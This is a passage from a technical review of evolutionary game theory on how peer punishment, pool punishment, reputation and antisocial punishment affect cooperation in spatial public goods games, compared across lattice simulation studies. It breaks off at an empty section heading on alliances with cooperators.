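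Newer maps have a similar layout. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025), in *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, studied synergy factors of r = 2.5 and r = 4.0 with K = 0.1. When the fine was too small, defectors took over at r = 2.5 and coexisted with cooperators at r = 4.0. The thresholds were lower at r = 4.0. The model also has a second kind of punisher, who doubles both the fine and the cost in some groups. At r = 2.5 and a cost of 0.4 per defector, defectors lost their dominance at a fine of 0.46 per punisher when the doubling applied in groups where most members contribute, and at 0.54 when it applied in the other groups. (On this report's scale, the cost and both fines are four times as large.) Punishing is most useful where contributors are in the majority, because many punishers then share the work of fining a few defectors.

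Lee and colleagues describe the difference as a saving of about 15%, but this refers to the basic fine. In groups where most members contribute, the more successful punishers charge twice that amount, so defectors there are not fined less. The threshold also depends somewhat on the starting arrangement. When the simulations began with uniform blocks of 20 × 20 players, the higher threshold fell from 0.54 to 0.51.

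### Three ways to fall short

Defectors usually take over the whole population because the fine is too small to protect punishers. They can do so only if r is too low for cooperators to survive by themselves. A small increase in the fine may then have no effect, especially at r = 2.0, where there is no phase in which a few punishers persist.

At high costs, defectors can also take over when the fine is large enough for punishers to beat them in the absence of cooperators. Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó found this at r = 2.0 with a cost of 3.2. Punishers gain ground from defectors once the fine exceeds 3.99, but if cooperators are present, defectors usually still take over until the fine reaches about 5.9. As in the run at r = 1.7, cooperators do better than punishers beside defectors. Here they spread along the front in a layer one player thick, and defectors advance through it into the punishers'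 territory. Once the punishers are gone, the defectors eliminate the cooperators too. The second-order free-rider problem therefore occurs here on a lattice that normally prevents it. With fines between about 5.9 and 8.4, all three strategies survive, and above 8.4 punishers take over completely. The 2010 maps do not show these phases because they cover lower fines and costs.

Punishment fails differently when punishers die out and cooperators and defectors share the lattice, as in the run at r = 4.4 with a cost of 0.3. The second-order free-riders have outcompeted the punishers, but the population ends up no worse off than it would be without punishment. A larger fine or a lower cost has no lasting effect here until it allows punishers to displace the cooperators.

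Punishers may also displace the cooperators, who are the second-order free-riders, without being able to remove the defectors. Every increase in the fine then reduces the number of defectors, so the fine doesn't have to reach a threshold before it helps. But punishers have to keep paying to fine defectors as long as any remain.

### What the population pays

The maps show which strategies survive, but not how much the population loses to fines and punishment costs. These losses can differ greatly between populations that the maps place in the same phase. Each time a lone defector among punishers plays its five games, it loses 5β and the punishers around it lose 5γ in total. At r = 3.8, with a fine of 0.326 and a cost of 0.1, punishment destroys about 2.1 units, while the defector's contributions would have added 14. At r = 2.0, with a fine of 8.4 and a cost of 3.2, punishment destroys 58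 units, while the contributions would have added 5. In both cases, a slightly larger fine leads to a population of punishers.

Losses end when the last defector disappears, but this can take millions of iterations near the line where defectors die out. The label "punishers" also covers populations in which cooperators and punishers are still drifting, because rare mutations would eventually lead the punishers to win. The maps therefore show an outcome that a real group might not last long enough to reach.

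If new defectors keep appearing, the losses continue. In *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, Han, Duong and Perc (2024) calculated the total payoff in a well-mixed population of 50 who play the prisoner's dilemma and switch strategy at random 1% of the time. Punishing a defector costs 1 unit, and the fine ranges up to 5. Punishing defectors usually produced more cooperation than rewarding cooperators did, but a lower total payoff, and larger fines usually reduced that payoff further. The result does not carry over directly to a lattice, where a large enough fine can remove the defectors and so end punishment. It is more relevant to the phase in which punishers and defectors coexist.

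Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, also study total payoff on lattices, but with rewards from an outside institution instead of fines from other players. They subtract the institution's spending from the players' total payoff and find that the reward per person that maximises the result differs considerably from the one that achieves cooperation with the least spending. A comparable study of peer punishment would need to show the total payoff at each combination of fine and cost, including what players lose before the population settles.

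## Groups of three: a lattice on which non-punishing cooperators persist

On the square lattice, a large enough fine leaves only punishers in the long run. In an earlier lattice model, however, Brandt, Hauert and Sigmund (2003, *Punishment and reputation in spatial public goods games*) found that punishment can drive out the defectors and still leave many cooperators who never punish. At some synergy factors, these second-order free-riders make up most of the population. Punishers prevail over them only when players have some chance of learning who punishes.

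### Severe punishment in small groups

The players occupy a hexagonal lattice and play the public goods game in groups of three. A player who contributes 1 unit gets r/3 back from that contribution, so contributing is a net loss when r is below 3. The four strategies are the same as in the 2010 papers. Defectors who punish other defectors soon disappear because, as Hauert explains, they do especially badly among themselves.

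Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001), in *Reward and Punishment in Minigames*, had studied these strategies in a well-mixed population with two players per game. Punishment alone did not lead to cooperation there, but even a very small effect of reputation made a cooperative outcome possible. The 2003 study placed the strategies on a lattice and examined punishment with and without reputation.

Each punisher takes 1.5 units from every defector in its group and loses 1 unit for each defector it punishes. A defector facing two punishers therefore loses 3 units, and a punisher facing two defectors loses 2, so on the scale of the previous sections the fine β is 3 and the cost γ is 2. This punishment is far more severe than in the square-lattice run at r = 4.4, where each punisher took only 0.025 units from a defector.

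All three members of a group receive the same share of the pool, here called S, so r has no effect on who does best within the group:

- With two punishers and a defector, each punisher nets S − 2 and the defector S − 3.
- With a punisher, a cooperator and a defector, the cooperator nets S − 1, the defector S − 1.5 and the punisher S − 2.
- With a punisher and two defectors, each defector nets S − 1.5 and the punisher S − 3.

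Two punishers together do better than a defector, but a group's only punisher does worst. The synergy factor matters because neighbours also belong to different groups, and players in clusters of contributors receive larger shares.

### Two possible endings

Without punishment, cooperators survive alongside defectors if r exceeds about 2.07 and eliminate them if it exceeds about 2.48. Punishment lowers the survival threshold to about 1.35. It also prevents coexistence, so above the threshold either the contributors or the defectors die out, depending on the strategies' initial shares and arrangement. Hauert adds that chance can decide the outcome on a small lattice when r is close to the threshold. Defectors usually seem to be winning at first, and contributors catch up later.

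Punishment may lower the threshold because, on a straight front, it takes more from defectors than from punishers. Three cells of a hexagonal lattice meet at each corner, so assume that each player belongs to six groups, one for each corner of its cell. The groups of a cooperator at the front then receive 14 contributions in total, and those of the defector opposite receive 4. After contributing 6 units, the cooperator earns 10r/3 − 6 more than the defector, which is positive when r is above 1.8. If the contributors are punishers, the one at the front loses 4 units by punishing and the defector loses 6 in fines. This adds 2 to the difference, which is then positive when r is above 1.2. The simulated thresholds, 2.07 and 1.35, are slightly higher, as expected if real fronts are ragged.

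By the same arithmetic, a lone defector among punishers earns less than its neighbours at any r, and so does a lone punisher among defectors at any r below 3. Each population can therefore resist a single intruder, so the starting pattern matters. For punishers to spread from a mixed start, some of them presumably must start close enough together to form a cluster that can grow.

### Why free-riders remain and the pattern freezes

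If the defectors die out, the survivors are a mixture of punishers and cooperators. The cooperators' share increases with r and can reach 80%. Hauert gives two reasons for their success. As r rises, cooperators become better at displacing defectors on their own, so they depend less on punishers. Once the defectors are gone, punishers lose their advantage, so nothing removes the remaining cooperators.

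The high cost of punishing probably adds to the number of non-punishing cooperators. On the straight front above, a punisher spends 4 units on punishing, so a cooperator in the same position earns 4 more, which makes a neighboring punisher more likely to copy it. In the square-lattice run at r = 4.4, the corresponding difference was only 0.175.

Once the defectors are gone, the fate of punishers and cooperators depends on how players copy each other. In the 2003 model, all players update at the same time and imitate only neighbours who earned more than they did. Without defectors, every player nets r − 1 in every group, so no one has a higher-earning neighbour to imitate and the pattern of punishers and cooperators stays fixed.

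Under the noisy imitation rule of the 2010 papers, the patches would keep drifting even with very little noise, because players copy an equally successful neighbour half the time.

The frozen pattern preserves punishers without giving them any advantage. *Darwinian Evolution of Cooperation via Punishment in the "Public Goods" Game* (2010) describes what can happen to punishment without such an advantage when strategies continue to vary. In its well-mixed model, genes set each player's probabilities of contributing and punishing. When punishment was effective and reduced the punisher's own payoff only slightly, defectors almost vanished, and the gene for punishing began to drift because selection no longer favoured it.

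### How reputation breaks the tie

In a second version of the 2003 model, players can gain a reputation for punishing or not punishing. A contributor, whether a cooperator or a punisher, whose two partners never punish has a 10% chance of finding this out. If it does, it keeps its unit in that game, since no one will fine it.

This gives punishers an advantage even when no defectors are left, as the average payoffs in each kind of group show:

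- If at least two members are punishers, everyone has a partner who punishes. All three contribute and net r − 1.
- If one member is a punisher and two are cooperators, only the punisher has two partners who never punish. It keeps its unit in 10% of games and earns 1 more than the cooperators in those games, an average lead of 0.1.
- If all three are cooperators, each keeps its unit 10% of the time. They net 0.9 × (r − 1) on average, which is less than punishers earn among themselves if r is above 1.

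Along a straight border between a patch of punishers and a patch of cooperators, again with six groups per player, these differences give the punisher an average lead of 0.1 × (10r/3 − 2). At r = 2 the lead is about 0.47, which is small compared with a total payoff of about 6. But if players imitate only higher earners, cooperators will tend to copy punishers rather than the reverse.

Punishers therefore spread, and Hauert reports that they dominate for most values of r above the threshold. The remaining cooperators are few and scattered. A single cooperator surrounded by punishers always has partners who punish, so everyone in its groups contributes and it earns as much as its neighbours. It can survive, but if a neighbour also becomes a cooperator, the two share groups with a punisher who can exploit them. Reputation thus prevents cooperators from spreading by neutral drift.

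Reputation also lowers the threshold for contributors to survive from about 1.35 to about 1.25, because it makes cooperators harder to exploit. When a defector is in a group with two cooperators, each cooperator keeps its unit a tenth of the time, so the defector receives a tenth less on average. Brandt and colleagues describe the overall result as a paradox in which "less-cooperative individuals make more-cooperative societies". Punishing becomes worthwhile because players exploit partners they don't expect to punish them.

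Defectors in the simulation can also learn that a partner punishes and then contribute to avoid the fine. In the well-mixed version, Hauert found that this mattered much less than the temptation to exploit partners who do not punish.

It is less clear how well the mechanism would work in larger groups, where a player can safely exploit the others only if none of them punishes. In *Reputation based on punishment rather than generosity allows for evolution of cooperation*, dos Santos and Wedekind (2015) note that reputation becomes harder to use in public goods games as groups grow and errors become more frequent. They conclude that a reputation for punishing can still support cooperation in sizeable groups, whereas a reputation for generosity does not.

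### Cooperation that makes everyone poorer

With fines larger than 1.5, punishers can sustain contributions even when r is below 1, meaning that the group gets back less than it contributes. At r = 0.9, each player loses 0.1 per game if everyone contributes but breaks even if everyone defects. Hauert calls this a "perverted" form of cooperation. EvoLudo, the website that hosts Hauert's simulations, reports it for the version with punishment alone, so it does not require reputation.

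Imitation allows this outcome because players compare their payoffs only with their neighbours'. A punisher may lose by contributing and still earn more than a defector who pays fines. On the straight front, punishers earn more than defectors if r exceeds 3 − 1.2 × (the fine each punisher imposes). At a fine of about 1.67, they can advance at r = 1, and at 2.5 they could advance even if contributions returned nothing. Simulations would probably need somewhat higher fines because fronts are ragged.

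Once everyone punishes, no single player can gain by defecting. At r = 0.9, a defector saves 0.7 in each group but loses at least 3 in fines. The population would be better off if everyone stopped contributing at once, but players change strategy one at a time, in response to their neighbours' payoffs.

This harm continues after the last defector disappears because contributing is itself wasteful, whereas the losses to fines and punishment costs on the square lattice end at that point. A high share of contributors is therefore a poor measure of success unless r is above 1.

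### Why the square lattice gave a different result

The two models differ in several ways at once. The table compares the 2003 model without reputation to the square-lattice run at r = 4.4. Fines and costs use the same scale as in the previous sections.

| | Brandt and colleagues | Helbing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice and group size | hexagonal, 3 | square, 5 |
| Updating | all players at once | one player at a time |
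| Copying when payoffs are equal | never | half the time |
| Fine β and cost γ | 3 and 2 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| r at which cooperators survive without punishers | 2.07 | 3.74 |
| r at which cooperators eliminate defectors without punishers | 2.48 | 5.49 |
| Outcome with punishment | all defectors, or punishers and cooperators | punishers and a few defectors |

The treatment of ties certainly explains the freeze, which can be derived from the rules without simulation. A frozen pattern never changes, so the longer runs by Helbing and colleagues cannot fully explain the contrast.

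However, ties do not explain why there are so many cooperators when the freeze occurs. If a mixture with 80% cooperators drifted instead of freezing, the cooperators would probably take over. On the square lattice, punishers are usually in the majority by that stage, so the two models must also differ in what happens while defectors are still present.

The severity of punishment is a plausible cause. The fine in the 2003 model may remove defectors before indirect territorial competition has gone far, while the high cost makes punishers more likely to turn into cooperators at the front. This explanation fits some results from the square lattice, where high costs also eliminate the phase in which punishers and defectors coexist, and with it the long period in which punishers could displace cooperators. But this is an inference, since the models being compared also differ in their groups and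 copying rules.

The range of synergy factors probably matters as well. The square-lattice maps stop at r = 4.4, well below the 5.49 at which cooperators can eliminate defectors without punishers. In the 2003 model, cooperators can do this at any r above 2.48. Defectors then cause them no lasting losses that would give punishers an advantage, which is consistent with the increase in cooperators' share as r rises. If this is right, many cooperators should also survive on the square lattice at r above 5.49.

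Researchers have only partly tested the effects of lattice shape and group size. Szolnoki and colleagues compared several lattices in games without punishment, including one with six neighbours per player and groups of seven. The thresholds shifted, but the same three outcomes appeared: only defectors, only cooperators, or both. In games with punishment, Helbing and colleagues found that punishers could also displace cooperators in groups of 9, 13, 21 and 25. These tests make it less likely that the square lattice is a special case, but they do not include groups as small as three.

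The evidence on simultaneous updating comes from a game without punishment. In *Effects of inhomogeneous activity of players and noise on cooperation*, Guan, Wu and Wang (2007) found that noise in copying can raise or lower the share of cooperators, depending partly on whether players update together or in turn. Update timing could therefore affect how many cooperators survive the early stages of the 2003 model, though it does not help keep the pattern frozen afterwards.

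Rare mutations would probably reduce the contrast at low r, where new defectors would again harm only cooperators. Above r = 2.48, cooperators could eliminate new defectors without punishers, so mutations would help punishers much less.

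## Punishment paid for in advance

In the models described so far, punishers pay only when they fine someone. Societies also fund police forces or hire enforcers before anyone has broken a rule. Evolutionary game theorists call this pool punishment, and call punishment by individuals peer punishment. Pool punishers contribute to the public good and also pay into a punishment fund, whether or not anyone defects.

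Where there are no defectors, peer punishers earn as much as cooperators, which protects them from being displaced. Pool punishers lose this protection because they pay in advance, so they earn less than neighbouring cooperators everywhere, even deep inside a patch of contributors. A pool punisher that pays γ in each of its five groups has a total payoff 5γ lower. With γ = 0.1 and the usual noise of K = 0.5, it copies a neighbouring cooperator with a probability of 73%, while the cooperator copies it with a probability of 27%. Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc note that pool punishers eventually die out on a lattice with only these two strategies. Pool punishers therefore depend on defectors to keep cooperators away from them.

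### One punisher per group is enough

Szolnoki and colleagues studied pool punishment on the same square lattice, with the same groups of five and the same imitation rule as in the work on peer punishment. The payoffs from one group are:

- cooperator: r × (contributors)/5 − 1
- pool punisher: r × (contributors)/5 − 1 − γ
- defector: r × (contributors)/5 − β if the group has at least one pool punisher, and r × (contributors)/5 if it has none

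As before, β is the most a defector can lose to fines in one group and γ is the most a punisher can spend there. But the punisher now always pays the full γ, and a single punisher fines every defector in the group the full β.

The group from the first section has two cooperators, one punisher and two defectors, with r = 3.5, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.4. Under peer punishment, each defector earns 1.9 and the punisher earns 0.9. Under pool punishment, each defector earns 1.3 and the punisher earns 0.7. Either defector would then gain 0.5 by contributing, because this avoids a fine of 0.8 at a net cost of 0.3. If both contributed, the cooperators would earn 2.5 each and the punisher 2.1, because the punisher would still pay 0.4 into the fund. A second pool punisher in the group would pay as much as the first without increasing the fine.

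The payoffs also show how fine and cost compare on a straight front between pool punishers and defectors. A defector at the front has a punisher in four of its five groups, so it loses 4β, while the punisher opposite pays 5γ. The punisher's lead is

11r/5 − 5 + 4β − 5γ.

Each increase of 0.1 in the cost thus requires an increase of 0.125 in the fine to keep the lead the same. Szolnoki and colleagues found this ratio in their simulations. When there is little noise in copying, the line between victory for defectors and victory for punishers has a slope of 4/5 on a plot of cost against fine.

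### From defection to a cycle

With peer punishment, a large enough fine leaves only punishers in all the maps described earlier. With pool punishment, a large fine usually leads to a cycle. Cooperators displace pool punishers because they don't pay into the fund. Defectors then displace cooperators because no one is left to fine the defectors, and pool punishers displace defectors. This pattern is called cyclic dominance and works like rock, paper, scissors. Peer punishment produces a similar cycle only when fines and costs are high, because cooperators earn more than peer punishers only near defectors.

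The table shows which strategies survive at low cost (0.01 in the first two rows and 0.05 in the third) as the fine rises.

| r | Small fine | Medium fine | Large fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | defectors | punishers and defectors, then punishers alone | all three in a cycle |
| 3.5 | defectors | punishers and defectors | all three in a cycle |
| 3.8 | cooperators and defectors | punishers and defectors | all three in a cycle |

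At r = 2.0 and a cost of 0.01, the outcome changes three times between fines of about 0.6 and 0.7, so punishers take over the lattice only in a narrow range of fines. They can also take over at costs above about 0.11, when the fine is between the values that leave only defectors and those that produce the cycle. Punishers presumably succeed under these conditions because cooperators do worst there. Defectors eliminate the cooperators before the cooperators can spread among the punishers.

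This victory lasts only if no cooperator reappears. A lone cooperator on a lattice of pool punishers earns 5γ more than each of its neighbours, and no defectors remain to stop it from spreading. Rare mutations can therefore undo the victory of pool punishers, although they speed up the victory of peer punishers.

At r = 3.5, punishers never reliably take over the whole lattice. With a cost of 0.4, the cycle is stable only at fines above 1.30. Just above that value, almost all players are defectors, with a few islands of punishers and cooperators. The punishers' islands grow, while the cooperators' islands shrink and usually disappear. A few cooperators survive because their island touches a growing island of punishers, which the cooperators quickly take over. Defectors then break up the enlarged island of cooperators, and the process repeats.

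With somewhat smaller fines, the shares of the three strategies instead swing more and more widely until one dies out. If the cooperators disappear first, the punishers take over the lattice. If the punishers disappear first, only defectors remain, because the cooperators cannot survive without punishers. The same fine and cost can therefore lead everyone to contribute or everyone to defect, depending on chance.

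At r = 3.8, where cooperators can live alongside defectors, a large enough fine lets punishers abruptly displace the cooperators through indirect territorial competition, as with peer punishment. Raising the fine further brings the cooperators back. At a cost of 0.05, all three strategies then survive in the cycle, but at a cost of 0.1, the punishers gradually die out as the fine rises, leaving the same mixture of cooperators and defectors as without punishment. With peer punishment at the same r and cost, a fine of 0.326 is enough to remove every defector.

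The cooperators first return in a different kind of cycle. At these moderate fines, punishers cannot clear all the defectors from their territory, so the two coexist there. This mixture displaces areas of pure defectors, cooperators displace the mixture, and defectors displace the cooperators. Szolnoki and colleagues describe the mixture as an alliance that competes as a unit against single strategies.

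### Why a higher fine can leave fewer punishers

A higher fine strengthens pool punishers against defectors. But when the strategies displace one another in a cycle, having fewer defectors also helps cooperators, who lose less territory and spread further among the punishers. The punishers' share therefore falls as the fine rises.

A simple model without spatial structure shows the effect. When two strategies meet, punishers displace defectors, defectors displace cooperators, and cooperators displace punishers, each at a fixed rate. Gains and losses balance when each strategy's share of the population is proportional to the displacement rate between the other two. If all three rates are equal, each strategy holds a third of the population. If a higher fine doubles the rate at which punishers displace defectors, the cooperators' share rises to a half, while punishers and defectors fall to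 a quarter each.

Ecologists call this result the "survival of the weakest". Szolnoki and colleagues found that a higher cost can also increase the punishers' share, because punishers then displace defectors more slowly, which leaves more defectors to hold back the cooperators. This effect is limited because a high cost also directly helps cooperators against punishers. Above a threshold cost that depends on the fine, the punishers disappear or survive only by chance, except at r = 2.0, where they can take over before the cost becomes too high.

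Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, derived a formula for the fine at which the cycle begins. It applies to very large networks in which every player has k neighbours, none of whom are neighbours of one another, and in which payoffs only weakly influence copying. The fine must exceed

(k + 1)/2 × (1 − r/(k + 1) + γ).

On a square lattice with r = 2.0 and a cost of 0.1, the formula gives a threshold fine of 1.75. In the simulations, where payoffs strongly influence copying, the cycle exists at a fine of only 0.79, so the formula is more useful for understanding the mechanism than for predicting exact values. Below the threshold, a population that starts with all three strategies ends up with only defectors. In a well-mixed population, this happens at any fine if r is smaller than the group size.

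Networks and well-mixed populations differ when punishers are rare. A lone punisher on a network fines its neighbours, the same players who compare payoffs with it. In a large well-mixed population, the same fines affect only a tiny fraction of the defectors, so a lone punisher earns less than the rest however large the fine is.

### Why small lattices mislead

Simulations of pool punishment can settle on an outcome that would not last on a larger lattice. Szolnoki and colleagues showed this with r = 2.0, a cost of 0.1 and a fine of 0.79. On a 390 × 390 lattice with a random start, only punishers remained after 1,000 iterations. When it started with large blocks of each strategy instead, the same lattice settled into the cycle. The researchers then put the two outcomes side by side, and within 1,600 iterations the cycle had spread over the punishers' territory.

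The random start is misleading because cooperators do badly while the strategies are still mixed together. On a small lattice, they may all die out before the punishers have formed the patches that cooperators could later invade. A larger lattice makes it more likely that some cooperators survive, and they can then spread the cycle everywhere. At these parameter values, a random start gives a reliable result only on lattices with more than 1,500 sites on a side.

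Even on lattices with more than 5,000 sites per side, the alliance cycle at r = 3.5 rarely appears from a random start, because the cooperators die out too quickly. Punishers and defectors then seem to coexist permanently, but adding a block of cooperators as small as 10 × 10 can start the cycle.

Szolnoki and colleagues therefore recommend testing the possible outcomes against each other. They divide the lattice into large rectangles, place different sets of strategies in them, and prevent copying across the borders until each rectangle has settled. Then they open the borders and see which outcome spreads. The one that spreads would also prevail in a very large population. In a smaller population that starts from a random mixture, punishers may well take over, and may keep control as long as no cooperators arrive.

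### Peer punishers against pool punishers

Like cooperators, peer punishers save money at the expense of pool punishers, because they don't pay into the fund and spend nothing on punishment when there are no defectors. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010) compared the two kinds of punishment in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons*, using a well-mixed population whose members could also stay out of the game for a fixed income. They calculated how common each strategy is in the long run if players always copy higher earners and very rarely switch strategies at random. In a population of 100, the calculated shares are about 95% for peer punishers and 0.3% for pool punishers. If everyone has to take part in the game, both kinds of punisher lose to defectors.

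Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó ran the same contest on the square lattice, where participation is compulsory. They gave both kinds of punisher the same basic fine and cost and compared two versions of peer punishment. In the "hard" version, a peer punisher pays the full cost and imposes the full fine for each defector, so several peer punishers in one group can impose several times the fund's fine. Pool punishers died out under this version at all three synergy factors tested (2.0, 3.5 and 3.8). The earlier results on peer punishment at high costs come from this version, and adding pool punishers did not change them.

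In the "weak" version, the fine and cost per defector are a quarter as large, the scale used for peer punishment in the earlier sections. A peer punisher's total cost is then never higher than a pool punisher's, and it is lower unless all four other group members defect. Pool punishers nevertheless do better in this version, because weak peer punishers are less effective against defectors.

At r = 3.8, pool punishers survive only if the cost is below about 0.025. With a cost of 0.005, the survivors change five times as the fine rises:

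1. cooperators and defectors
2. peer punishers and defectors
3. pool punishers and defectors
4. both kinds of punisher and defectors
5. peer punishers and defectors
6. peer punishers alone

Pool punishers can win the indirect contest as long as defectors separate the islands of contributors, because a single pool punisher imposes the full fine. As the fine rises further, the strips of defectors between the islands narrow, and islands of peer and pool punishers merge more often. Peer punishers earn more where the two meet, so they displace the pool punishers. Separation by defectors therefore protects pool punishers from peer punishers, just as it protects peer punishers from cooperators.

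At r = 2.0, peer and pool punishment can cancel each other out. With a cost of 0.1, peer punishers prevail if the fine exceeds 0.978. Just below that value, only defectors survive, even though a large enough block of pool punishers could displace them if no other contributors were present. A single cooperator or peer punisher inside the block can spread through it, and defectors then displace the newcomers. At a slightly lower fine, all four strategies coexist. At a still lower fine, cooperators, pool punishers and defectors survive through the familiar cycle. Raising the fine can therefore turn partial cooperation into universal defection before it produces universal contribution.

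Peer punishers can take the cooperators' place in the cycle. With r = 2.0, a fine of 0.7 and a cost of 0.025, peer punishers displace pool punishers, pool punishers displace defectors, and defectors displace peer punishers. When Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó let this cycle compete with the one that includes cooperators, the cycle with peer punishers took over the lattice. At this fine, peer punishers are too weak to resist defectors, so they survive by spreading among pool punishers, just as cooperators do.

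The contest is also hard to simulate. With a fine of 0.78 and a cost of 0.1, most runs on a lattice of 5000 × 5000 sites ended with only defectors or only pool punishers, and very few reached the cycle with cooperators. To check that the cycle was stable, the researchers let it develop on a smaller lattice and then replaced half of the players with peer punishers, and the cycle recovered.

### Fining those who do not pay

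Members of a punishment fund pay before the game begins, so others can identify those who have not paid even when everyone contributes to the public good. This gives the fund one advantage over peer punishers, who behave exactly like cooperators when there are no defectors and so cannot be told apart from them.

Sigmund and colleagues found that this advantage reverses the result of the contest between pool and peer punishers. When the fund also fines contributors who have not paid into it, pool punishers displace peer punishers and dominate the population almost all the time. Letting peer punishers fine cooperators makes no difference, because they rarely have the opportunity. However, a population of pool punishers is poorer. With the values used in the paper's simulations, each member earns 1.3 per game, compared with 2 in a population of peer punishers. The result still requires that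 players can stay out of the game.

On the lattice, pool punishers can survive without fining cooperators, even in a game that everyone has to play. But they usually share the lattice with defectors, and often with cooperators too, and they rarely survive in competition with peer punishers. The well-mixed result is therefore too strict about when pool punishers can survive, but it is a fair guide to which kind of punisher usually wins.

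Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, added fines on cooperators to the lattice model. These fines apply to the whole population, whether or not a punisher is nearby. Over the five games each player takes part in, a punisher pays 1 unit into the fund, a defector loses the full fine, and a cooperator loses a fixed fraction of it.

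With r = 4.0 and a fraction of one half, the outcome depends on whether the fine is above or below 2. At a fine of 1.99, cooperators displaced the punishers and coexisted with defectors, while at 2.01, punishers displaced the cooperators. The two runs looked alike after 100 iterations, had begun to diverge after 1,000, and had settled after 10,000.

The switch occurs at 2 because a cooperator then loses the 1 unit that it saves by not paying into the fund. At 1.99, cooperators earn 0.005 more than punishers in the same position, and at 2.01 they earn 0.005 less. Perc concludes that spatial structure can solve the second-order free-rider problem for institutions, but here the problem is solved mainly by the fine on cooperators. Above 2, the fine takes more from them than they save by not paying, and the switch would occur at the same fine if payoffs were compared in a well-mixed population.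 The lattice lets contributors survive against defectors at synergy factors well below five.

Perc also calculated whether the fund could afford its fines, assuming that each fine costs the fund as much as it takes from the offender. At r = 3.4, the fund can break even with up to half of the lattice defecting. It never breaks even where cooperators survive, because in this model they survive only where punishers have died out, and the fund then has no income. The calculation doesn't affect the game, so players keep paying fines even when the fund is in deficit.

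Salahshour (2021), in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, makes the fines depend on what punishers pay. In the 2011 model, one punisher's payment is enough to fine one defector or four, and Salahshour objects that it is unclear where the extra resources come from. In the new model, each punisher pays 1 unit into a fund, and the total is multiplied by a factor ρ to give the amount available for fines. A share α goes towards fining cooperators and the rest towards fining defectors, with each share divided equally among the offenders of that kind. Defectors can set up their own fund to fine contributors, a form of antisocial punishment.

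In a well-mixed population with groups of nine, punishers can prevail if r and ρ are high enough and α is suitable. If the fund spends too little on fining cooperators, the cooperators displace the punishers, and if it spends too little on fining defectors, punishment does not become established either. When r is low and ρ is high, the antisocial punishers take over.

Salahshour then placed the players on a lattice of 200 × 200 sites, each with eight neighbours. As described in *The evolution of punishing institutions* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, all players update at once and tend to copy the highest earners around them. Over much of the range of r, both kinds of punisher needed a higher ρ to become established on the lattice than in the well-mixed population. But prosocial punishers replaced antisocial ones at a much lower r, so a punishing institution that formed on the lattice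 was more likely than one in the well-mixed population to punish defectors rather than contributors.

How the fund divides its fines may explain why the lattice is an obstacle. With α = 0.5 and ρ = 5, a cooperator loses more than the 1 unit it saves only if its group has more than two punishers for every five cooperators. In a well-mixed population where every strategy starts with an equal share, most groups meet this condition. On a lattice, cooperators inside a patch have no punishers in their groups, so they lose nothing. Wang, Perc and Szolnoki found a much smaller effect in the same direction in a model that doesn't fine cooperators. There, the minimum fine that pool punishers need to survive against defectors is less than 1% higher on a square lattice than in a well-mixed population.

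Prosocial punishers need a lower ρ near the value of r at which cooperators begin to survive without punishing. Punishers can also help cooperators even when the punishers themselves do not survive. In a run with r = 4 and ρ = 3.47, antisocial punishers spread first, and then blocks of prosocial punishers displaced them and the other defectors. Cooperators, the second-order free-riders, formed small patches among these prosocial punishers and slowly replaced them across the lattice, with narrow bands of defectors surviving among the cooperators.

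Salahshour also tested a fund that returns unused money to those who paid in. In a well-mixed population, punishment can then become established even if the fund never fines cooperators, and refunds make prosocial punishment easier to establish on the lattice too. Refunds remove the main disadvantage of paying in advance, but they can also make paying profitable in itself. When there is no one to fine, each punisher gets back ρ units for the 1 unit it paid. If ρ is greater than one, punishers make a profit that cooperators who refuse to pay miss out on.

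## When defectors do the punishing

Players who contribute nothing can also punish. Helbing and colleagues give the example of a country that misses its own emissions targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, but presses other countries to meet theirs. The equivalent player in the game is a punishing defector, who fines other defectors and can thereby help contributors survive. Antisocial punishers also contribute nothing, but they fine those who do. Antisocial punishment is common in experiments and threatens contributors, though on a lattice the threat depends on how the other defectors behave.

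### Defectors who fine other defectors

A punishing defector loses payoff with every fine it imposes and every fine it receives, including those from other punishing defectors. In the earlier group of two cooperators, one punisher and two defectors, with r = 3.5, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.4, each defector earns 1.9. If one defector starts fining the other, its own payoff drops to 1.8, but the other's drops to 1.7. The punishing defector now earns more than the defector beside it, and players copy neighbours who earn more. Punishers gain no such advantage over cooperators, because they don't fine cooperators.

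The advantage depends on punishing defectors being rare. Suppose a lattice has no contributors, the fine is 0.12 and the cost of punishing is 0.005. A lone punishing defector spends 0.025 over its five groups and lowers each adjacent defector's payoff by 0.06, so it earns 0.035 more than they do. Along a straight front between patches of punishing and plain defectors, the punishing defectors earn 0.205 less than the players opposite, because they fine one another. This fits the conclusion of Helbing and colleagues that punishing defectors can hold out against plain defectors only if they have contributors to exploit.

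With the same fine and cost and r = 3.5, Helbing and colleagues found that punishers and punishing defectors can survive together. The run started with equal shares of all four strategies on a 100 × 100 lattice. After 250 iterations, cooperators had disappeared and plain defectors were the most common. Over the next several thousand iterations, the two punishing strategies stayed close together and spread. By iteration 12,000 the plain defectors were gone, leaving clusters of punishers and punishing defectors.

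Punishing defectors benefit from the punishers' contributions, and punishers benefit because punishing defectors help fine the plain defectors. Punishing defectors are also weaker opponents than plain ones. In a population of punishers and punishing defectors, everyone fines, so a player who does not contribute loses the full 5β wherever it stands. A plain defector on a straight front with punishers loses only 7β/4. With the values from this run, the punisher's lead at such a front is 3.31 against punishing defectors and 2.90 against plain ones.

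This coexistence is fragile because raising either the fine imposed on punishing defectors or the cost they bear for punishing eliminates them. That is why they occupy such a small region in the maps from 2010. Their help to punishers is less specific to one model. Nakamaru and Iwasa (2006), in *The coevolution of altruism and punishment*, studied the same four strategies on a lattice under two other rules, in which a player's score affects either its survival or its reproduction. Under both rules, punishing defectors helped punishers spread, and cooperators hindered them.

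### An alliance with cooperators

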